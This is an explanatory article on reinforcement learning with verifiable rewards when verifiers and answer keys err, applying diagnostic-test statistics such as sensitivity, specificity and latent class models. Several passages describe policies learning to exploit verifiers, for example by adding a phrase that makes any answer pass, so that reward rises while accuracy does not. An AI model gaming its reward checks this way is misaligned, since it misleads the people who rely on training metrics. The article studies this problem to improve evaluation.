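# Training AI against verifiers when the ground truth is unreliable

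## How a verifier turns answers into rewards, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using an automatic checker, called the verifier, to decide whether each of the model's answers earns a reward. The verifier may compare the final number in a math answer with an answer key, or run the model's code against a set of tests. The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. Training shifts this distribution toward answers that the verifier accepts.

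The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. It gives a model 10 points if the verifier finds the answer correct and none otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a small program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on rule-based rewards. They chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such scorers.

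That refusal is harder to keep up outside mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes how researchers have since extended RLVR to medicine, science and open-ended writing. In these areas, the verifier is often a second language model that marks answers against a rubric, a list of criteria whose weighted total serves as the reward. Training reinforces whatever answers the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

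### One training step

Most current work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one iteration into four operations: sample a group of answers to the same prompt, score each one, normalise the scores within the group, and update the policy. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step.

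Take a single question from such a step, and suppose that the verifier accepts 4 of the 16 answers. Those 4 get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of the accepted answers and lowers that of the rejected ones, in proportion to these numbers. Two other terms in the formula keep the policy from moving too far at once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures only how an answer compares with the others from the same prompt, and that every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same value. If all 16 answers get the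 same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

Suppose one of the 4 accepted answers is wrong and one of the 12 rejected answers is right. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the three correct answers that were accepted. The right answer gets −0.58, so the update makes it less likely. Nothing later in the step corrects either mistake, because the rewards are GRPO's only information about which answers are correct.

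### Three sources of error

A rule-based checker with crude rules for comparing fractions may reject a policy's correct answer of 12/36 because the key has 1/3, an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so that any rejection was provably an error, and ran the pairs through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One checker accepted every unreduced fraction, while another returned no verdict on any of them. In one configuration, 93.0% of the failures came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

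Rule-based checkers also reject correct answers that models actually write. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that rule-based mathematics checkers rejected on average 14% of the answers that GPT-4o judged correct. For example, a checker may reject "3 hours" when the key is "180 minutes". Checkers can also be too lenient. One of Xin's four checkers accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000, because it allowed a deviation of one part in ten thousand.

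When the answer key is wrong, even a flawless checker will reject the right answer and accept any answer that repeats the key's mistake, every time the policy responds to that prompt. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, show a question about business etiquette in Japan for which the recorded best answer includes the line "women are expected to take the lead in business meetings". The answer recorded as worse covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. They also traced errors that builders of new benchmarks had copied unchanged from old ones.

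Telling a faulty answer key from a faulty grader takes someone who knows the subject. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that automatic graders had marked wrong on physics benchmarks. In one case the grader gave no credit to P/(3√6) because the same quantity was written in the key as √6·P/18. In other cases the reference solution was wrong, or the question left out an assumption that the answer needed. On the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, the physicists blamed the grader or the benchmark in 148 of 152 cases and the model in 4. On those benchmarks they reviewed only questions where every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Faulty keys and graders are concentrated among such questions, so these counts don't show how often keys and graders fail in general.

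The remaining source of error is disagreement among experts. Suppose that a prompt describes a patient and asks whether to operate or wait, and that of ten specialists with the full record, six would operate and four would wait. If the key is "operate", it is unclear whether the verifier should reject "wait". Repairing the question resolves some apparent disputes. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the 50 problems in one benchmark of condensed-matter theory, 29 of them after repairs such as stating a missing convention. Land and Bikel, however, found items with no single defensible key, including some with pairs of near-equivalent answers. Those cases are mild compared with the surgical example, where the specialists have all the information they need and the question needs no repair.

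Such a dispute is a different kind of problem from a clumsy checker or a mistaken key. In the 12/36 and Japanese etiquette examples, the verdict was wrong about a fact, and better software or a more careful review would make it more accurate. Asking a hundred specialists about the operation instead of ten would measure their disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. Somebody has to choose what "correct" means, and that choice affects both the policy's measured accuracy and the verifier's error rate. Suppose the policy answers "operate" half the time and "wait" half the time. If the majority view defines correctness, the policy is right in 50% of cases, and a verifier that accepts only "operate" makes no errors. If any option that a substantial minority of specialists would defend counts as correct, the policy is right in 100% of cases, and the same verifier wrongly rejects half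 of its answers.

Even mathematics involves a small choice about what to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false acceptance.

### Measuring a verifier

Once "correct" has an agreed meaning, two numbers from the evaluation of medical tests describe how a verifier errs. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The false-negative rate is 1 − Se and the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. The policy's true accuracy θ (theta) is the share of its answers that are correct, and its pass rate R is the share that the verifier accepts.

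Let a policy produce 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct, and let the verifier have Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Rejected | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The true accuracy is 0.4 and the pass rate 0.48. In general,

R = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

which here is 0.36 + 0.12. A training log would contain the 0.48 and none of the table's four inner cells. Of the 480 answers that earn a reward, 120 are wrong, which is one in four.

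The share of rewards that go to wrong answers depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were correct, as might happen early in training on hard prompts, the same verifier would accept 45 right answers and 190 wrong ones, so about four in five rewards would go to wrong answers. The pass rate can also understate the policy's accuracy. If 900 answers were correct, the verifier would accept 810 of them plus 20 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 0.83 against a true accuracy of 0.9.

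Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, condenses the two error rates into one number:

J = Se + Sp − 1

In the example, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so J, the gap between them, is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any bonus given equally to right and wrong answers and leaves the gap as the learning signal. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the verdicts carry no information. When J is below zero, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and Rad and colleagues call the verifier anti-informative.

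J doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected. A verifier with Se = 0.7 and Sp = 1 also has J = 0.7, but on the same 1,000 answers it would accept 280 right ones and no wrong ones.

### Random and systematic error

The table also leaves out which 120 wrong answers got through. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on any other feature of the prompt or answer. The standard model of random error flips the verdict with a fixed probability. Systematic error depends on other features of the prompt or answer, so it recurs whenever those features do. The paper's examples include a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword and one that rejects correct answers in a certain format.

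The 120 false acceptances could be scattered by chance over all 600 wrong answers, or they could be the 120 wrong answers that open with a confident phrase. Se, Sp, J and R would be the same in both cases. But only in the second case can the policy learn to trigger the errors, by using the phrase more often. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a policy can trigger may stall or reverse it, according to the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect.

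Xin's lenient checker accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one, but that average hides a rule. The checker accepted all of these answers when the correct number was at least 10,000 and none when it was smaller. A rule-based checker normally gives the same answer the same verdict every time, so its errors are systematic almost by construction. The coin-flip model may still be a fair approximation when many unrelated quirks cause the errors and the policy controls none of them, but that assumption needs to be checked for the particular verifier.

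### From patients to answers

Epidemiologists have worked with these quantities for decades, and most of their vocabulary carries over to training.

| Evaluating a medical test | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|
| Patient | Answer |
| Disease present | Answer correct |
| Test | Verifier, together with its answer key |
| Positive result | Reward of 1 |
| Prevalence of the disease | True accuracy θ |
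| Share of patients who test positive | Pass rate R |
| Share of positives who are ill | Share of rewarded answers that are correct |
| Reference standard | Trusted label |

When researchers evaluate a new medical test, they use a reference standard to determine who really has the disease. The counterpart for evaluating a verifier is a trusted label, a judgment made by the best procedure available, such as careful expert review. Experts make mistakes too, but a trusted label deserves more confidence than the verifier's verdict. The answer key is part of what is being tested, because the verifier uses it to grade answers. Scoring a verifier against its own answer key will reveal misread fractions but miss every mistake in the key.

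Two differences limit the analogy. The smaller is that patients in a study are usually separate cases, whereas answers come in groups that share a prompt and an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight answers, though some of that correlation may reflect the prompt's difficulty. With that much correlation, 1,000 answers give about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as 212 independent ones would.

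The larger difference is that a policy changes at every training step in whatever direction the verifier rewards, whereas a disease does not adapt to the test. Suppose the policy in the example finds a phrase that makes the verifier accept any answer, and adds it to all 1,000 answers while being right as often as before. The pass rate rises from 0.48 to 1, while the true accuracy stays at 0.4. Specificity falls from 0.8 to 0, and J from 0.7 to 0, even though the verifier itself has not changed. This could not happen if the errors were purely random, because the error rates would then stay constant throughout training, as Egashira and colleagues note.

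Error rates can also change without any such exploit, because a better policy writes different answers. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, partly because only the strong models solved the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models producing the answers got stronger. Both results compare different models. For verifiers that have an answer key, Gupta and Joshi treat the same shift within a single training run as a hypothesis. They recommend measuring the error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

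## What happens when a test is judged against an imperfect reference

Trusted labels contain mistakes, and so do medical reference standards. Even a biopsy can be wrong. Scoring a test against a fallible reference gives an apparent sensitivity and specificity that can be far from the true values. They may be too low or too high, depending largely on whether the test and the reference make the same mistakes.

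### When the errors are unrelated

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, half of them correct, so θ = 0.5. The verifier has Se = Sp = 0.9 and the reference has Se = Sp = 0.8. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that they are unrelated among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, regardless of how the reference labelled them.

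| | Reference label "correct" | Reference label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 correct answers | 400, verifier accepts 360 | 100, verifier accepts 90 |
| 500 wrong answers | 100, verifier accepts 10 | 400, verifier accepts 40 |
| Total | 500, verifier accepts 370 | 500, verifier accepts 130 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row will calculate a sensitivity of 370/500 = 0.74. The apparent specificity is also 0.74, because the verifier rejects 370 of the 500 answers labelled "wrong", but the true value of both is 0.9.

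Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the general formulas step by step. With Se_R and Sp_R for the reference, they are:

apparent Se = [θ × Se × Se_R + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] / [θ × Se_R + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_R)]

apparent Sp = [(1 − θ) × Sp × Sp_R + θ(1 − Se)(1 − Se_R)] / [(1 − θ) × Sp_R + θ(1 − Se_R)]

The first denominator is the share of answers that the reference labels correct. The numerator is the share of answers that the reference labels correct and the verifier also accepts, whether or not they are actually correct.

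*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) rearranges these expressions to isolate the bias. Apparent sensitivity is lower than true sensitivity by the verifier's J times the share of the reference's "correct" labels that are mistaken, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. So under independence, the bias is always downward for any verifier better than chance, and it grows with J. Apparent sensitivity is accurate only if the reference never labels a wrong answer correct, and apparent specificity is accurate only if it never labels a correct answer wrong.

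This bias has led researchers to discard at least one good test, a blood test (an ELISA) for the bacterial infection melioidosis (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013, *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*). Its specificity was 73.1% when judged against bacterial culture. But culture missed more than a third of the infections, so many of the ELISA's apparent false alarms were real cases. Lim and colleagues used a latent class model, which treats the true state as unobserved, and estimated the specificity at about 95%.

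The bias also depends on θ. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the same verifier and reference would give an apparent sensitivity of 0.35 and an apparent specificity of 0.88. With 900 correct answers, the two figures would swap. A team that scored its verifier against the same imperfect labellers at the start and end of training could see large changes in the verifier's apparent error rates even if the true rates stayed the same.

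An imperfect reference can distort the error rates reported for verifiers. Using GPT-4o as the reference, Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject 14% of the mathematics answers it judges correct. If 5 in every 100 of GPT-4o's acceptances were mistaken, and the checkers rightly rejected those 5, the true false-negative rate would be 9 in 95, or 9.5%.

Anyone who knows the reference's error rates can use the formulas to estimate a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. In one of Sherwin's examples, the reference has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and the correction raises the test's sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.91. The calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent of the reference's errors.

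### When the errors are shared

It is often hard to believe that a test and its reference err independently. Subtil and colleagues give two reasons why medical tests err together: they may rely on similar biology, or both may catch severe cases and miss mild ones. Both reasons plausibly apply to AI training too. A language model that has learned from the same textbooks as the experts may repeat a misconception from those books, and one fine-tuned on experts' verdicts may also learn their mistakes. Subtle errors in long answers, like mild cases of a disease, are easy for both experts and models to miss.

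Suppose the verifier's true sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and the reference's are still 0.8, but the verifier errs only on answers that the reference also gets wrong. Of the 500 correct answers, the reference mislabels 100, and the verifier rejects 50 of those. Of the 500 wrong answers, the reference labels 100 "correct", and the verifier accepts 50 of those. The verifier therefore accepts 450 of the 500 answers labelled "correct" (400 correct answers and 50 wrong ones), so its apparent sensitivity is 450/500 = 0.90. Its apparent specificity is also 0.90.

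In the formulas of Subtil and colleagues, shared errors add a term to the apparent figures. This term is the covariance between the two tests' results, averaged over correct and wrong answers, divided by the share of answers with the label in question. The covariance here is 0.08, because the two tests both accept 80% of the correct answers, whereas independent tests would both accept 72%. Dividing by 0.5 gives +0.16, which exactly cancels the −0.16 from before, so the apparent figures match the true ones only by coincidence.

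Carrying the overlap to its limit gives a verifier that copies the reference's every verdict, mistakes included.

| Verifier | Share of verdicts that are right | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Se = Sp = 0.9, errors independent | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Se = Sp = 0.9, all errors shared | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The least accurate of the four scores highest, and a team choosing by agreement would pick it over a perfect verifier.

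Even a moderate correlation between the errors of a test and those of its reference can make the test look more accurate than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference detects half of all infections and never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also appears to have 80% sensitivity if the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.4 between the two tests among infected patients raises the apparent sensitivity to 96%.

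The backwards calculation also fails in the shared-error case above, where it would turn an apparent sensitivity of 0.90 into an impossible "true" value of 1.17. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested two such corrections on simulated data. The better one recovered the true values when errors were independent, but neither did when errors were clearly correlated. The better method also produced impossible values when the disease was very rare or very common, or when the sample was small, so an impossible value doesn't prove that errors are shared.

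### What 95% agreement with experts means

In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers of new tests to report positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement, instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", when the comparison method doesn't qualify as a reference standard. The arithmetic is the same, but these names don't imply that the study measured how often the test is correct.

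A simple calculation shows how much an agreement rate reveals about accuracy. When verdicts are either "correct" or "wrong", the verifier and the experts disagree exactly when one of them is mistaken and the other isn't. So

disagreement = verifier's error rate + experts' error rate − 2 × (share of answers on which both are mistaken)

If a verifier agrees with experts on 95% of answers, its error rate can differ from theirs by at most five percentage points. If the experts are right about 80% of answers, the verifier is right about between 75% and 85%. If they are right about 95%, the range is 90% to 100%. Agreement is therefore evidence of the verifier's accuracy only to the extent that there is separate evidence of the experts' accuracy. It can't show that the verifier is better than the experts, because correcting their mistakes would lower agreement. Where experts disagree about the right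 answer, the 95% measures how often the verifier matches whichever view supplied the labels.

An overall agreement rate also doesn't show which errors the verifier makes. If experts accept only 5% of a policy's answers, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with them 95% of the time, but its J is 0. The FDA gives a less extreme example with two tests that each agree with the comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people. One test is positive for 40 of the 41 people who are positive by the comparison method, and the other is positive for 40 of 59.

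A verifier that agrees with these experts 95% of the time can usually stand in for them on answers like those in the sample. That may be all a developer wants if the experts' judgment is the standard the policy is supposed to meet.

### Combining several references

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on how to evaluate a test without a complete or perfect reference. It sorts the methods into four groups. The first contains about 51 methods for cases where a gold standard exists but only some patients receive it. The second contains seven that correct for a reference whose error rates are known. Methods in the third combine several imperfect references, and the fourth is a mixed group that includes agreement studies.

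The simplest way to combine several tests is with a fixed rule, called a composite reference standard. In *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (1998), Alonzo and Pepe proposed it for infections such as chlamydia, where culture almost never gives a false positive but misses some cases. Their composite counts a patient as infected if either culture or a second test, PCR, is positive. They used it to judge a third test, an enzyme immunoassay, on 324 specimens from clinics in China and Taiwan. The middle row of the table uses discrepant analysis, in which researchers run PCR only where the immunoassay and culture disagree.

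| Reference | Specimens counted as infected | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 0.870 | 0.977 |
| Culture, with PCR for disagreements only | 26 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| Culture or PCR positive | 29 | 0.828 | 0.990 |

An either-test rule suits component tests that rarely give false positives. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show that when the components do give false positives, each added test raises the composite's sensitivity but lowers its specificity. Three independent tests with a specificity of 0.95 each would make a composite with a specificity of 0.86. In the typhoid example, a reference test with no false positives correctly put the new test's sensitivity at 80%. Adding a second reference test that gave false positives lowered the estimate to 52.5%.

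The equivalent for verifiers is to build labels by merging several automatic checks. Like culture, rule-based mathematics checkers that are strict about format miss some true positives, so it makes sense to count an answer as correct if any of them accepts it. A suite of software tests needs the opposite rule, since each test catches only some bugs and a correct program should pass them all. In both cases, whoever builds the labels should fix the rule in advance and leave out the verifier under evaluation. Schiller and colleagues also warn that a composite can inflate a new test's apparent accuracy if the two share errors, so combining three language models with similar training may be little better than using one.

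Support for composite reference standards has declined somewhat. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) objects that they give a yes-or-no classification and ignore its uncertainty, and recommends latent class models instead.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis, the middle row of the table above, saves testing by using a third test only when the first two disagree, since two tests that agree are probably right. In the chlamydia data, this avoided PCR tests on 294 specimens that were negative on both culture and the immunoassay. When researchers did run PCR on those specimens, two were positive, and counting them accounts for part of the drop in sensitivity from 0.923 to 0.828. If nine had been positive, sensitivity would have been 0.667.

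The FDA gives an example of 220 patients in which a new test and a comparison method agree on 211, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, run on the nine disagreements, shows that the new test was right in eight. If the researchers change the comparison method's results wherever the third test contradicts them, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%, and the new test's apparent sensitivity rises to 45/46, about 98%. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%. The revision misses seven patients on whom both methods were wrong, because the third test was used only where they disagreed. Revising results this way can only raise agreement, even if a coin flip replaces the third test.

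Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that discrepant analysis can move the figures closer to the truth or further from it, depending on where the reference's errors lie. Their remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

In one worked example, 3,000 specimens are divided into four groups by their results on the new test and the reference. A perfect third test is then run on 200 specimens from each group. Multiplying each group's share of all specimens by the proportion of its checked specimens that came from ill people gives an estimate for the full set: 65% come from ill people and are positive on the new test, and 3% come from ill people and are negative. The new test's estimated sensitivity is therefore 0.65/0.68, or 95.6%, compared with 90% when it is judged against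 the reference alone. The 800 checks give about the same precision as testing 1,450 specimens directly, and the method does not assume that the tests' errors are independent.

A developer who asks experts to review only the items where a strong model's answer conflicts with the key is doing the equivalent of discrepant analysis. This is a sensible way to find mistakes to fix, but not to estimate how many remain, because it skips every item where the model and the key agree on a wrong answer. Readers of any relabelled benchmark, such as the medical-calculation set MedCalc-Bench, should ask whether the reviewers also sampled items where the model and the key agreed.

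Medical studies still differ in how they handle conflicts between a test and its reference. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* describes a trial that used antibody tests and hospital records to build an enhanced reference, but only for patients with conflicting results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also reports an investigation of the conflicts, but its performance figures come from the original, unresolved data.

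### Reviewing some answers more often than others

Discrepant analysis is one of a class of problems in which a test's result influences who gets the reference test. Doctors rarely order an invasive biopsy for a patient whose scan was clear. If researchers then analyse only the patients who had biopsies, they introduce verification bias.

In the previous section's example, the policy gave 400 correct answers out of 1,000, and a verifier with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8 accepted 480 answers and rejected 520. A team worried about undeserved rewards might have experts review all 480 accepted answers and a random tenth of the rejected ones. We assume that the experts make no mistakes.

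| | Found correct | Found wrong | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (480) | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Rejected (520) | 4 | 48 | 52 |

Taken at face value, the reviewed answers give a sensitivity of 360/364 = 0.99 and a specificity of 48/168 = 0.29. The verifier seems to accept nearly every correct answer and most of the wrong ones.

The standard repair is the correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It rests on the fact that, within each verdict, the reviewed answers are a fair sample. Among accepted answers, 360/480 = 75% are correct, and among rejected ones, 4/52 = 7.7%. Weighting these shares by how often each verdict occurs gives

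Se = (0.48 × 0.75) / (0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.077) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9

and the same steps for the wrong answers give Sp = 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. In effect, each reviewed rejection counts ten times.

That weight makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in the number of correct answers found. If the experts had happened to find two among the 52 rejections, the estimate would be 0.95, and with six it would be 0.86. The method also fails if reviewers pick the rejected answers that look most promising, since these don't represent the rest. Some of the methods that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues catalogue address this kind of selection, but they require assumptions about how the answers were selected. Reweighting can't help if nobody reviewed any answers from one group. The physics review by Ansari and colleagues covered only questions that the model had failed, so it gives no information about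 wrong answers that graders accepted.

Using different reviewers for the two groups creates a related problem, differential verification bias. For example, if physicians checked the accepted answers and a cheaper language model checked the rejected ones, the two estimates would contain different reference errors.

### Expert panels, and keeping the verifier out of them

When no single test can serve as a reference, medical researchers often ask a panel of experts to diagnose each case. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* describes a careful version, in which three physicians reviewed each patient's record and chose among bacterial, viral, non-infectious and indeterminate. They did not see each other's choices or the result of the new blood test. Each patient's label was the diagnosis that at least two of them chose.

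A majority vote helps most when the members err independently. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time would then reach the right verdict in 89.6% of cases. If all three learned the same mistaken rule, the panel is no better than one of them. Panels also follow different procedures, so a reader needs to know what the members saw and how they decided. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) surveyed published studies for these details and recommended what to report. *The LEADING guideline* has since set out reporting standards.

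The trusted labels for a verifier in law or medicine will usually come from such a panel. The first feature to copy is that the physicians did not know the blood test's result. Otherwise the evaluation suffers from incorporation bias, which arises when the test being evaluated helps determine the reference. Suppose a three-member panel consists of the verifier and two experts, each independently right 80% of the time. Even a verifier that answers by coin flip will agree with the panel's majority 66% of the time, because its own vote counts towards the majority. It would agree with labels it had no part in 50% of the time.

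A verifier rarely gets a formal vote on the labels, but it can still influence them. Experts may see its verdict and reasoning before they give their own, or start from an answer key that the same model drafted. In both cases the verifier's mistakes can pass into the labels, and the evaluation will then count them as correct. The FDA advises anyone who constructs a reference standard to do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens. For a verifier, that means writing the grading rules before anyone has seen its output and hiding its verdicts from the experts.

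### Easy cases and hard cases

Even a flawless reference gives misleading error rates if the cases in a study differ from those seen in practice. The FDA describes studies that compare severely ill patients with very healthy people and omit the difficult cases between them. This makes the test look better than it will in a clinic, an effect epidemiologists call spectrum bias. It differs from the effect of prevalence because it concerns the kinds of ill and healthy people in the sample as well as how many there are of each.

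Suppose a verifier rejects 98% of blatantly wrong answers but only 60% of near misses, such as a sound treatment plan with the wrong dose. On a validation set where 90% of wrong answers are blatant, its specificity is 0.94. If training then removes most of the blatant mistakes, so that 80% of the policy's wrong answers are near misses, specificity falls to 0.68, even though the verifier still rejects each kind of wrong answer at the same rate. This kind of shift may contribute to the fall in specificity that Gupta and Joshi cite for a verifier applied to stronger models.

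It is risky to validate a verifier on convenient answers, such as textbook solutions paired with deliberately spoiled copies, or the outputs of an older model. For diagnostic tests, the FDA asks for subjects who span the whole range of a disease and come from the population that will take the test, with results reported separately for relevant subgroups. For a verifier, that population is the current policy's answers, and useful subgroups would include near misses, unusual formats and each specialty the prompts cover.

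Hard cases can also disappear from a sample after collection. Some checkers return no verdict on answers they can't parse, and leaving those answers out will probably bias the estimates. One option the FDA suggests for inconclusive medical test results is to calculate every figure twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. The choice is clearer in training if the software gives an unparsed answer a reward of 0. This has the same effect on the policy as a rejection, so the error rates should count it as one.

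## Estimating error rates without any trusted labels

A team can count how often several verifiers agree on thousands of answers without knowing which answers are correct. Latent class models, like the one Lim and colleagues fitted to the melioidosis data, use these counts to estimate each verifier's sensitivity and specificity and the policy's true accuracy θ.

If two verifiers make unrelated errors, they can agree more often than chance predicts only because both respond to whether the answer is correct. The more their agreement exceeds chance, the better they must be at telling right answers from wrong ones.

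### Counting data against unknowns

Two verifiers, A and B, grade the same 1,000 answers. Both accept 300, only A accepts 180, only B accepts 80, and neither accepts 440. Because the four counts must add up to 1,000, only three of them are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: θ and a sensitivity and specificity for each verifier. Many solutions fit, including these three:

| | θ | Se of A | Sp of A | Se of B | Sp of B |
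|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is perfect | 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| B is perfect | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Both make errors | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Each row reproduces the four counts, so a larger sample wouldn't help choose between the rows. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one solution, and this model isn't. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem in a study of 93 specimens from infected wounds. A latent class model of PCR and culture alone gave estimates that depended on where the software began its search, so the researchers dropped it and added a third test.

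In general, k tests in s populations give (2^k − 1) × s free frequencies. If each test has the same error rates in every population, there are 2k + s unknowns.

| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Five tests, one population | 31 | 11 |

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) worked out the design with two tests and two populations. Its example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. From the agreement counts alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and Tine 3.1%.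 In a separate study of 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

The method assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true disease status. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests don't fit that description well, so the match with the culture-proven patients is reassuring, although it checks only the rate of missed cases, not the rate of false alarms.

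Having as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a usable answer. If θ is the same in both populations, the second population adds no information. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the prevalences are merely similar. They also stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population, which puts the second assumption in doubt.

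### A solution for three verifiers

With three verifiers, one set of answers is enough. Add a verifier C to the example, which splits the 1,000 answers as follows.

| Accepted by | Answers |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 219 |
| A and B only | 81 |
| A and C only | 81 |
| B and C only | 36 |
| A only | 99 |
| B only | 44 |
| C only | 114 |
| None | 326 |

The pass rates are 0.48 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.45 for C. If A's and B's verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.48 × 0.38 = 18.2% of answers. They actually both accept 30%. The difference is the covariance of their verdicts, c_AB = 0.1176. Under conditional independence it equals

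c_AB = θ(1 − θ) × J_A × J_B

where J_A and J_B are the values of Youden's J for A and B. The same calculation gives c_AC = 0.084 and c_BC = 0.084. Multiplying c_AB by c_AC and dividing by c_BC cancels J_B and J_C:

θ(1 − θ) × J_A² = 0.1176 × 0.084 / 0.084 = 0.1176

One more equation is needed to separate θ from J_A, and it comes from the three-way association. For each answer, take each verdict (1 or 0) minus that verifier's pass rate, and multiply the three differences together. The average of this product over all answers is t = 0.01176, and in theory

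t = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × J_A × J_B × J_C

Squaring t and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)] = 1/6. So θ(1 − θ) = 0.24, which means θ is either 0.4 or 0.6, and J_A² = 0.49.

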